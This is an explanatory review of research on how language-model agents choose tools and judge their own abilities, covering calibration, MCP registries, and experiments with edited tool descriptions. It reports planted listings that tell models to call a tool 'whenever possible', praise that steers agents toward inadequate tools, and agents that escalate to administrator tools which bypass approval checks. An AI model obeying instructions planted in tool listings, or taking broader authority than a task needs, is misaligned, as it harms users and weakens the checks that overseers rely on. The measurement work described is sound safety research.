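# How well language-model agents judge the abilities of their tools and of themselves

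## How agents choose tools, and what calibrated beliefs would be

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that acts by calling tools over one or more steps. A tool is software that the model can run by writing a request, such as a web search, a calculator, a company's customer database, or a second language model that takes over part of the work. At each step, the agent can do the work itself or call a tool. It usually has to choose before it has seen the tool do anything, relying mostly on a short text from the tool's provider.

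An agent that chooses a tool badly may pay for a search it did not need, replace its own correct answer with a tool's wrong one, or give a program write access to records the program only needs to read. Researchers study how well agents' beliefs about their tools and themselves match what each can do. Here, "belief" means the probability of success that a model states when asked, or that its choices imply.

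### One tool choice, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a user pastes in a clause from a German lease and asks for an English translation. The model can translate German unaided, but the application (the program between the user and the model) also offers it a tool named `translate_legal`. The next steps roughly follow OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*.

1. The application sends the user's request to the model, together with a listing for every tool on offer.
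2. The listings become part of the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. A tool listing is all that the agent sees of a tool before using it: its name, description and input fields. The description might be "World-class legal translation. Professional reviewers accept 95% of its output", and the input fields a passage and a target language.
3. The model writes either an answer or a call. A call is a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each input field.
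4. The application runs the tool with those values and adds the return, in this case some English text, to the prompt.
5. The model reads the request, the call and the return together, and writes its answer or makes a further call.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) treats a tool as a name, a description, parameters and an execution function. The agent sees the first three when it chooses a tool, but it never sees the code of the execution function, which determines whether the choice was a good one.

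Models read tool descriptions as part of the prompt. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar procedure for Claude, which by default can choose whether to call a tool. A tool provider's description of its own product therefore appears close to the developer's instructions. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing only a tool's description multiplied some models' use of it.

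In the invented description, "world-class" is praise and cannot be tested, but the 95% figure is a capability claim, a testable statement about what the tool can do. The agent cannot confirm the figure by reading the prompt, though it could try the tool on a few passages whose translation it already knows.

### Who writes the listings

Agents use tools mainly through function calling, in which a developer defines functions, the model writes structured calls to them, and the developer's code runs the calls. In the simplest arrangement, one developer writes both the tool and its description. That developer has good reason to describe the tool accurately, because they suffer from any mistake in either. OpenAI suggests that developers ask whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets.

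The Model Context Protocol (MCP) loosens that arrangement. It is an open standard for connecting applications to other people's tools, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which has since moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. A provider publishes a server, a program that offers one or more tools. When an application asks the server for its tools, it receives listings written by the provider. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Under the current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a listing has a name, a description, an input schema and a few optional fields, but no field for a measured success rate. One optional field holds annotations about the tool's behaviour,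 which applications must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Public registries list such servers, and some are very large. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) counts 45,340 entries in Baidu's MCP World and 17,858 in another marketplace, MCP.so. The MCP project also runs an official registry, and its launch notice describes the entries as maintainers' "self-reported information" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry checks that publishers own the account or domain they publish under, but leaves security scans and ratings to others (Model Context Protocol, *The MCP Registry*). Users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation" (Model Context Protocol, *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*). The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that do not work, but leave up buggy or low-quality ones. A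 working tool with an inflated description seems safe from removal, since the policy's examples of marketing spam are servers that do nothing but marketing or whose code is unrelated to their description.

### Four beliefs that can be wrong

An agent that calls `translate_legal` relies first on a belief about what the tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found a published tool whose provider says it gives local weather forecasts but whose code looks up exchange rates. They ran a language-model checker on 19,200 Python tools from 2,214 servers, and it flagged a mismatch between description and code in 9.93% of the tools. The most common kind was overclaiming, where the provider advertises a function that the code lacks. It made up 35.4% of the mismatches and affected about one tool in 28. A further 11.3% of tools had no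 description at all. When the researchers checked 400 of the verdicts by hand, they found eight false alarms and five misses. Because the checker had cleared far more tools than it flagged, the true share of mismatches is if anything a little higher.

The next belief is about how often a tool works, which a provider can leave out even when it describes the tool's function honestly. Some listed tools do not work at all. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135, and 195 of them ran. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports a similar figure for servers that users reach over the internet, with 76 of 179 addresses from two registries accepting a connection. Even a server that runs can return bad results, such as poor translations.

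An agent's choice also depends on whether it believes it could manage without the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish a model's need for help, which depends only on the model and the task, from the usefulness of a call, which also depends on the tool. An agent that underrates itself will tend to call tools it could do without (overuse), while one that overrates itself will tend not to call tools it needs (underuse).

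Finally, the agent has to judge whether a particular result is correct. Knowing that a tool is right 95% of the time is not enough to identify the wrong results. MCP results carry an error flag for problems such as an invalid date or a service that is down, but the flag isn't set for a fluent mistranslation.

Any of these beliefs can be wrong while the others are right. An agent might know exactly what `translate_legal` does and notice when it returns a bad translation, yet overrate the tool's reliability and underrate its own German. Correcting one belief may not correct the others. For example, a more accurate description of the tool doesn't change the agent's opinion of its own German.

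### Calibration, overconfidence and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities of success match how often success occurs. If a calibrated model puts its chances at 0.8 on each of a hundred tasks, it completes about eighty of them. Overconfidence is the amount by which the average predicted success rate exceeds the actual success rate.

Predictions also differ in discriminatory power, which is how well they separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model had given a higher prediction to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

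The table applies these measures to two invented models that attempt the same six tasks with the same results.

| Task | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | success |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | success |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | failure |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | success |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | failure |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.50 | failure |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
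| Overconfidence | 0.325 | 0 | |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.50 | |

Three successes and three failures make nine success-failure pairs. Model A ranks eight of them correctly and wrongly places task 3 above task 4, so its AUROC is 8/9. It judges well which tasks are harder for it, but it is badly overconfident: it expects to complete 82.5% of the tasks and completes half. Subtracting 0.325 from each prediction would remove the overconfidence without changing the AUROC, because the order would stay the same. Model B is calibrated, because half of the tasks it gives a 0.50 chance succeed, but its predictions don't help at all in deciding which tasks to attempt.

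Zero overconfidence does not guarantee calibration, either. A model that gave 0.9 to each of the three failures and 0.1 to each of the three successes would also average 0.50.

Real models look more like A. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, but that most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. They distinguish in-advance confidence, a model's estimate of success before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives once it has an answer. The decision to call a tool depends on in-advance confidence, while after-the-fact confidence matters once the tool has returned a result for the agent to judge.

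### When a call is worth making

Let V be the value of a correct result, p_self the probability that the agent gets it right alone, p_tool the probability that it gets it right with the tool, and c the cost of the call in money and time. Working alone is worth p_self × V on average, and calling is worth p_tool × V − c. The agent should therefore call when

(p_tool − p_self) × V > c.

Wu and colleagues state the same principle in terms of test scores. They define the gain from a tool as the score with it minus the score without it, and consider a call worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) computes an agent's utility as its success minus a fixed penalty for each call. The value of p_tool depends on both the tool and how well the agent uses it. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model that Wu and colleagues tested, often failed to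 make good use of a calculator even on problems where it needed one.

In the lease example, suppose that V = 1, p_self = 0.80 and c = 0.05, and that the provider advertises a success rate of 0.95 for `translate_legal` when the true rate is 0.75. An agent that believes the advertisement expects to gain (0.95 − 0.80) × 1 − 0.05 = 0.10 from calling the tool, but its average gain is (0.75 − 0.80) × 1 − 0.05 = −0.10. The agent applied the rule correctly but used the wrong success rate. The call would have been worthwhile only if the tool succeeded more than 85% of the time.

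Now suppose the agent was also wrong about itself, and its true p_self is 0.60. The call then really does gain 0.10, because the rule uses only the difference between the two probabilities and both were too high by 0.20. Correcting only one of these beliefs can make the choice worse. If the provider corrected the listing to 0.75 but the agent still believed its own p_self was 0.80, the agent would do the work itself and miss that gain.

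The rule also has to apply task by task, because an average can hide that a tool helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, describe 500 people, things and other entities from real chat logs, with and without a web search. Search raised its factual score on 44% of the 350 entities where it had done poorly or middlingly alone, and lowered it on 32% of the 150 where it had done well. Some of those drops may be noise, because a score that starts high has more room to fall than to rise. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 on the same task without searching and 0.86 when it always searched, but choosing with hindsight when to search would have given 0.94. No agent has hindsight, and picking the better of two noisy scores inflates the result, but the gap suggests that much of a tool's value depends on knowing when to use it.

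When the number of calls is capped, the best policy is to spend them on the tasks with the largest gains. The agent then mostly needs to rank the tasks correctly, and it loses little if it overrates every gain by the same amount. Without a cap, the agent has to compare each gain with the cost of the call, so the size of its estimates matters as well as their order.

The agent must also account for risk. Let r be the extra expected harm from using the tool rather than working alone, where expected harm is the probability of an accident times the damage. The condition for using the tool becomes (p_tool − p_self) × V > c + r. Suppose `translate_legal` has an actual success rate of 0.95 but requires access to all the user's documents, with a 1% chance of a leak that would do damage worth 20. Then r is 0.20 and the call loses 0.10 on average. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time, has the same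 c and sees only the clause would gain 0.05 on average, so it is the better choice despite its lower success rate.

Researchers offer four explanations of why agents choose badly. The first is that agents follow the wording of a tool's listing, including any praise in it, regardless of what the tool can do. The second is that they prefer tools with wider access or greater advertised ability than the task needs. The third is that they misjudge their own abilities, and so get p_self wrong even when the listing is accurate. The fourth, which draws on work such as *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), is that a model's internal states already indicate whether it needs a tool, but its training has taught it to call one even when it doesn't.

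## The view that descriptions decide the choice

Researchers who hold this view argue that agents choose tools by their wording because they have almost no other information about them. For example, two translation tools might run the same code under different descriptions. If an agent that has tried neither regularly picks the same one, the reason must be what the tool's listing says, its position in the list, or something the model read about it during training.

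Some dependence on wording is therefore unavoidable. It would do little harm if agents relied only on information about the tool, but the researchers claim that agents also respond to wording that tells them nothing about it. This is plausible because a language model learns to act on the text in its prompt, which includes the provider's description. A provider could then get more calls by rewriting the description without changing the tool. Researchers can test this by editing the description of one of two identical tools.

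### Identical tools, different descriptions

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind, reported in the final version of *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. They took requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test set that pairs each request with one suitable tool. For each request, they added a second tool with the same interface and an edited description, and ran the pair in both orders. They measured the share of requests on which the model called a tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones.

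The most effective single edit was to add an assertive sentence, which calls the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and says the model should call it "whenever possible". Wang (2026) later reused this sentence in *Advertising to Agents*. With an assertive sentence of this sort, GPT-4.1 chose the edited tool up to seven times as often as an identical tool with the original description. When Faghih and colleagues combined several edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. If a model calls one of the two tools per request, a ratio of ten to one means it calls the edited tool in about 91% of requests and the original in about 9%.

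Claiming that a tool was actively maintained also strongly increased its use, as did naming a well-known company such as Google. Faghih and colleagues then tested the best edits against each other in 17 models. They report that assertive sentences and combined edits won most often, that maintenance claims did especially well with proprietary models, and that company names and numbers had subtler effects. Larger models and reasoning models were still vulnerable.

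These results show that descriptions can strongly affect which tool a model chooses, but not what the model is responding to. The assertive sentence contains an instruction as well as a boast, and a model might obey the instruction without forming any belief about the tool. Whether a tool is maintained is a fact that a buyer could reasonably care about. In *ToolTweak* (2025), Sneh and colleagues similarly report that optimised wording led agents to select a tool more often, but wording optimised for selection is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary sales language.

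Wording can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes on graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions of the tool it was given. The rate varied less for two other small models, from 81% to 96% for Qwen3-8B and from 79% to 87% for Llama-3.1-8B.

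### What predicts the choice among real listings

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with listings that providers had written for the marketplace RapidAPI. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text, and wrote 100 requests for each group that all five tools could serve. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

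If P₁ to P₅ are the shares of calls that the five tools receive, their measure of bias is

½ × (|P₁ − 0.2| + … + |P₅ − 0.2|).

The measure is the fraction of calls that would have to move to a different tool for every tool to get an equal share. It ranges from 0 to 0.8, which is the score of a model that always picks the same tool. Across seven models, the average ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of the models favoured the same tools. Some of that preference might be justified, because the researchers matched the tools by function but did not measure their reliability.

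The best predictor of a tool's share of the choices was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, as measured by a text-similarity score. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 50 tools. All seven measured features together, including length, age and readability, explained only 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39% in those of ToolLLaMA, an older open model for tool use.

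Promotional words seemed to matter very little, since their number had a correlation of between 0.09 and 0.13 with a tool's share. This is only weak evidence against the idea that praise influences agents' choices, because with 50 tools, a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.4, and real listings differ in many other ways.

Blankenstein and colleagues also changed the listings directly. Replacing the description of the most popular tool in each group with random text moved about 42% of Gemini's calls, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and more erratic effects. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "small perturbations", but the description edits replaced whole descriptions. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but did almost nothing in another.

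When the researchers scrambled the tools' names, descriptions and parameter descriptions all at once, the models spread their calls less evenly than before. This result fits the view badly, because a model that chose only by the meaning of the text should then have had no preference among the tools.

Their last experiment tested whether exposure in training can create a preference. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text full of references to one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and ended at 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give it. Repeated exposure seems able to make a model use a tool it had mostly ignored, but nothing in this experiment suggests that it can make a tool dominant.

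Input fields may explain some of the rest. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and tested five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every version of the tool could fulfil the request. When the models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` reduced how often they chose it to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. With `receiver` as the field name, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. The models probably interpreted `recipient_id` as requiring an identifier, but the request supplied an email address.

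Li and colleagues used a statistical model that separates the effect of each edit from the effect of list position. Among the effects distinguishable from zero, changing a tool's input fields multiplied its odds of selection by a median of about 46, compared with about 6 for explaining its parameters or results more fully in the description. *BiasBusters* had found that parameters were the least influential part of a listing, but it scrambled only the text explaining each parameter, while Li and colleagues changed the fields' names and structure. Li and colleagues did not test praise, so their results do not show whether it has more or less effect than the fields.

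The whole listing sways agents, not just the description, and this includes parts that providers write for other purposes. But much of this effect seems to come from agents trying to judge whether a tool suits the request. When a request asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second.

### Praise with no information in it

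Wang designed an experiment to isolate the effect of praise. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one of the tools. The listings described the tool's function identically, and neutral filler evened out their length. Wang used a script to confirm that no praise phrase contained numbers, units or words about capability. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, ran every pair in both orders, and reserved three of the fourteen applications for a single final test.

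The models were OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives the percentage-point rise in the share of trials in which they picked the tool with the added text.

| Added text | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Social proof | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
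| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

All four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the nano model picked the tool from 53% to 96%, and the mini model's share from 47% to 90%. Both models gained most of the increase possible, even though the text contained no instruction to call the tool. Superlatives accounted for most of the effect. For the nano model, the effects of authority and promised outcomes were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

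A checkable specification did no more than a single superlative to get a tool chosen. The difference between them was −3 points for the nano model and close to zero, give or take about 11 points, for the mini model. This is the strongest evidence for the view, because an agent that weighed statements by how informative they were should have preferred the specification. It is less clear how strong that preference should have been, since a 9 km grid may not matter to someone who asks whether it will rain in Paris.

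In the three applications that Wang had held out, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 points for the nano model and 31 for the mini model. No single kind had a significant effect on its own, but with so few trials the test could only detect effects of 16 points or more. Wang calls the results provisional because two independent raters have yet to confirm that the phrases make no checkable claims. The conclusions are the same with or without the phrases affected by the other planned exclusion.

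The evidence on other models is weaker. In an earlier exploratory study, Wang had five models choose between a sales-heavy description and a neutral one. All five chose the sales text more often, from 68% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. But the sales text was longer and included some words about capability, and Wang had picked applications where earlier runs showed large effects, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

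Claude responded less in most of the other tests too. In one test, no single kind of praise shifted its choices by more than 3 points, while superlatives alone shifted those of each of the other three models by at least 43. When given five tools, Claude picked the one with sales text in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance, while three other models picked that tool every time. Part of Claude's weaker response comes from its strong tendency to pick the second of two tools, which hides the effect of the text. In the two applications where that tendency nearly vanished, Claude picked the tool with sales text in 89% of trials.

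Results with real marketing copy are mixed. GPT-5.4-mini picked Brave Search, described in its vendor's own words, over DuckDuckGo in nearly every trial, while Claude split its choices evenly between the two. Such pairs also differ in brand and function, so these trials cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

If praise works this well, providers have good reason to write it. Suppose two providers offer identical tools and share revenue r in proportion to their calls, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by 23, Wang's estimate for the nano model. If neither uses praise, each earns r/2. If only one does, it gets 23/24 of the calls. If both do, each earns r/2 minus the cost of writing the praise, but a provider who then removes it falls to r/24. Both therefore keep the praise as long as it costs less than r/2 − r/24, which is 92% of r/2, although both would be better off if neither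 used it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Toolflation* (2026) studies a simulated market like this, in which buyer agents see only a code name and a description of up to 300 characters for each tool, so sellers can compete only through what they write.

### Order effects

An order effect is a change in an agent's choice of tool caused only by the order of the list. When Wang gave the nano and mini models two identical listings, both models picked the first tool about 86% of the time, so a tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher in first place than in second. In the applications held back for the final test, the gap was 65 points for the nano model and 35 for the mini model.

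Whether a model favors the first or second tool listed depends on the model. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 picked the first tool in at least 80% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second in 79%. Blankenstein and colleagues found effects of list position in all seven of their models. On their scale from 0 to 0.8, the effects ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

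Order matters most when the listings give an agent few other reasons to choose a tool. *BiasBusters* reports that models relied more on position in groups where no tool was a clear favourite, and Li and colleagues found that models often took the first tool when only the names differed. The gap Wang found fell to zero when one tool could not cover the place or language the request needed.

Praise can outweigh order, at least in the nano model. That model picked a tool with all four kinds of praise 98% of the time when it was listed second, but picked a plain tool only 76% of the time when it was listed first. For the mini model the figures were 82% and 86%, a difference well within the margin of error.

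These effects are so large that comparing tools in only one order is almost useless. If the praised tool always came first, a researcher could mistake a preference for the first position for a preference for praise, so all of these experiments vary the order.

### When the praised tool cannot do the job

If two tools are equally good, choosing the praised one does not harm the user, so Wang also added the praise to the descriptions of tools that could not do what the user had asked.

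When asked for a forecast for Nairobi, neither OpenAI model ever picked a weather tool that covered only the United States, however much its description praised it. The same was true in all eight applications where the limit was a region or a language. In the exploratory study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a tool with a sales-heavy description and the wrong coverage in 18% of trials.

Numeric limits gave a different result. In the four main applications with such a limit, praise raised the rate at which the nano model chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. The mini model's rate rose from 0% to 21% in the two of these applications where Wang tested it. The table shows the nano model's results for all four and, in the last two rows, for two applications that Wang had held out.

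| The task needs | Limits of the two tools | Picks inadequate tool, no praise | Picks inadequate tool, praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB or 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 search results | 5 or 20 | 8% | 68% |
| 40 attendees | 5 or 100 | 5% | 35% |
| 120 email recipients | 3 or 500 | 0% | 20% |
| A five-minute program run | 10 seconds or 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 or 10 million | 3% | 13% |

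To choose the right tool for the 300 MB file, the model has to notice that file size matters, convert 2 GB to about 2,000 MB, and see that 300 lies between 5 and 2,000. Even without praise, the nano model picked the 5 MB tool in half of the trials, no better than chance. It apparently made little use of the limits, so praise decided between two tools it could not otherwise tell apart. If the 2 GB tool always works, praise lowers the user's chance of success from 50% to 20%.

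The search results need another explanation. In those tests, the nano model picked the adequate tool 92% of the time without praise but only 32% of the time with it, so the model could usually compare the tools correctly, but praise often led it to choose the wrong one. Putting the tools' limits in separate fields reduced these errors.

Wang suggests that the choice is harder when the limit is in different units from the request, or when the tool falls only a little short. Six applications are too few to confirm this, and Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data. The tools' ability clearly affects the choice as well. In a related test with praise in the weaker tool's description, the mini model chose correctly between the 5 MB and 2 GB tools every time, though it failed in 42% of the search trials.

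Wang also added praise to tools that required more data than the task needed, such as a weather tool that required the user's contacts and precise location. With the praise, the nano model chose these tools only 3 points more often, and the mini model never chose one. But the request specified that the task needed no other personal data, so these trials cannot show whether an agent would notice excessive access without being told.

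## The view that agents favour more power than the task needs

On this view, agents tend to prefer powerful tools even when the tools' descriptions haven't been embellished. "Power" can mean advertised ability, such as a claim to solve the hardest problems, or authority, meaning what a tool can read, change or override. A form that edits one employee's record and a command that rewrites the whole staff database can both correct a misspelt surname, but an error in the database command does far more damage.

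Faghih and colleagues multiplied how often agents used a tool by editing only its description. If wording fully explains a preference for broad tools, that preference should disappear once the descriptions are neutral, but it should remain if agents favour power itself. On an easy task, extra power raises the expected harm, r, without raising p_tool. Under the rule for when a call is worth making, an agent with accurate beliefs would therefore choose the weaker tool.

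### Planted tools that advertise more ability

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted flawed tools among working ones to see which flaws agents overlook. They built 12 working tools for weather, maths, files, search and databases, and made six altered copies of each. One of the six, the capability mirage, has a description that overstates what the tool can do. Its listing ends with "ADVANCED: solves the hardest cases with research-grade accuracy".

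Eight models attempted each of 120 tasks under three conditions: with no planted tools, with the kinds of planted tool chosen for that task, and with all six kinds at once. Each combination ran three times with the tools in a different order, for a total of 8,640 runs. The table gives results for the second condition. Each figure is the share of tasks offering that kind of planted tool in which the model called it at least once. Six of the models are hosted, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

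| Planted tool | How it differs from the working tool | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Claims greater powers | 0.216 | 0.197 | 0.284 |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description omits | 0.094 | 0.209 | 0.181 |
| Granularity trap | Handles one fixed case, such as one city's weather | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old stored data, as its description admits | 0.021 | 0.144 | 0.117 |
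| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.009 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Parameter trap | Requires an input the agent cannot supply | 0.008 | 0.245 | 0.292 |

In one run, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of `convert_units` to convert 5 miles to kilometres. Even Claude Opus 4.8, the model least prone to this, once chose `advanced_news_search` over `news_search` to look up Nvidia's earnings. Anand and Chattaraj interpret such choices as a preference for the more powerful-sounding tool, made without checking whether the task needs it.

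Overall susceptibility, the average share of a task's calls that went to planted tools, ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two Claude and two Gemini models all stayed below 0.05, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.178 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.311. The small models fell for nearly all the traps, so their results provide little evidence of a specific preference for power. The case for that preference rests on the hosted models, which avoided most of the traps but not the mirage.

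The ranking may simply reflect how visible each defect was. An attentive reader can see what is wrong with a tool that carries an old date or requires a missing access key. The mirage's listing shows no such flaw, and the flaw in prerequisite blindness, which came second, is hidden too. It is also unclear whether the mirage had a defect at all. Anand and Chattaraj state that a prerequisite tool returns an authentication error, but they do not state what a call to a mirage returns, either in the main text or in the appendix on building the planted tools. If `advanced_convert_units` returned the right number of kilometres, GPT-4.1's choice did the user no harm.

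An agent that saw no difference between a tool and its mirage, and needed the tool once, would pick the mirage about half the time. GPT-4.1 picked it in 57.9% of tasks, while the other five hosted models averaged about 14%. Most of these models seem to have avoided the mirage, though less reliably than they avoided the other planted tools.

Anand and Chattaraj then softened the wording to check whether strong models were just spotting a phrase that exposed the mirage. They described the mirage as an "optimized variant with extended precision" and kept all the tools' names. Across 2,880 further runs, average susceptibility for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.075. GPT-4.1's rate of picking the mirage fell from 0.579 to 0.492. The original wording therefore accounts for some of the attraction, but the new description still mentioned extra precision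 and the tool's name still included "advanced". As Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge, the same phrase makes a mirage both easier to spot and more tempting, so the test cannot fully separate the two effects.

Models picked the mirage even less often when all six kinds of planted tool were present. GPT-4.1's rate roughly halved, from 0.579 to 0.286, and every other model's rate fell too. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that capable models read descriptions more carefully when several odd-looking tools compete. Some picks may have moved to other planted tools, though GPT-4.1's overall susceptibility also fell, from 0.311 to 0.244. The two conditions may not be fully comparable, because the mirage now appeared in every task, not only in those chosen for it. Still, a strong, fixed preference for power should not depend this much on which other tools are listed.

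Falling for a planted tool was associated with failure. Runs in which the model fell for one succeeded 52% of the time if it later switched to a correct tool, and 16% if it did not. However, these figures pool all six kinds of trap, and weak models both fall for more traps and fail more tasks anyway.

### Narrow and broad tools that can both do the job

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents choose between tools that differ in authority rather than advertised ability. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent one request and six simulated tools, three narrow and three broad. A broad tool grants wider access, changes more than the task requires, or bypasses a safeguard.

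Each of the six tools can complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a broad one. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, had to agree that every tool was sufficient, and two human reviewers then checked each scenario. The researchers also removed descriptions that made narrow tools look weak or broad ones look preferable, and barred words such as "safe", "dangerous" and "recommended". Agents can still see which tools carry more authority. In one scenario, a user asks to enrol a student in a biology course, and the options include `submit_advisor_enrollment` and `admin_force_entry_tool`.

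Over-privileged tool selection means using a tool with wider access or authority while a narrower, sufficient tool remains untried. Yang and colleagues measure it in two ways:

- The over-privileged tool use rate (OPUR) is the share of scenarios in which the agent does this within five turns.
- Pre-escalation exploration depth (PED) is the number of different narrow tools the agent tries before its first broad one. A depth of 0 means that it went straight for a broad tool, while 1 or 2 means that it escalated with a narrow tool still untried.

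Six of the eleven models had an OPUR above 30%. Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 64.9%, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5 were below 10%.

The rate also depended on the kind of authority the broad tool offered. The averages below are unweighted means of the eleven models' published rates.

| What the broad tool does | Average of eleven models | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 |
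|---|---|---|---|
| Uses administrator-level authority | 38% | 83.5% | 14.4% |
| Bypasses validation or approval | 34% | 87.1% | 5.2% |
| Makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 29% | 49.5% | 16.5% |
| Exposes more data than the task needs | 27% | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| Affects more users or systems than intended | 16% | 37.4% | 2.0% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that models favour actions that free them from constraints, such as using administrator access and skipping checks. This fits the averages but not every model. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both had their highest rates on lasting changes, though GPT-5.2's two highest rates are too close to rank with confidence.

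These figures are weaker evidence of a pull towards power than they appear. An agent that ignored the listings and picked uniformly at random from all six tools at every turn would start with a broad tool half the time. Otherwise its first call would fail, because in this benchmark the first call to each narrow tool always fails and a retry succeeds. After that failure, the chance of a premature broad call is 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, because half the time the agent picks a broad tool next, and a third of the time it picks another narrow one, fails, and again has an even chance of picking a broad one. Its OPUR would be 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 83%. Every model scored below that overall. Qwen3-8B did as badly as the random agent only where the broad tool used administrator authority or bypassed checks. The benchmark shows that many agents don't avoid excess authority nearly enough, which is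 a safety problem, but a different one from agents seeking authority out.

### What a failed call changes

The simulated failures are errors such as a lost connection or a service down for maintenance, not permission problems. Broad tools never fail. In the enrolment scenario, Qwen3-4B first called `submit_advisor_enrollment` and got an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying or using one of the two narrow tools it had not yet tried, it called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which enrolled the student and bypassed the constraints.

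GPT-5.2 escalated more often as errors repeated. In 5 of the 544 scenarios it went straight to a broad tool, in 13 it escalated after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. Together, these scenarios make up its OPUR of 9.7%. Fewer scenarios can reach each later stage, so the chance of escalating rose at least as fast as the counts.

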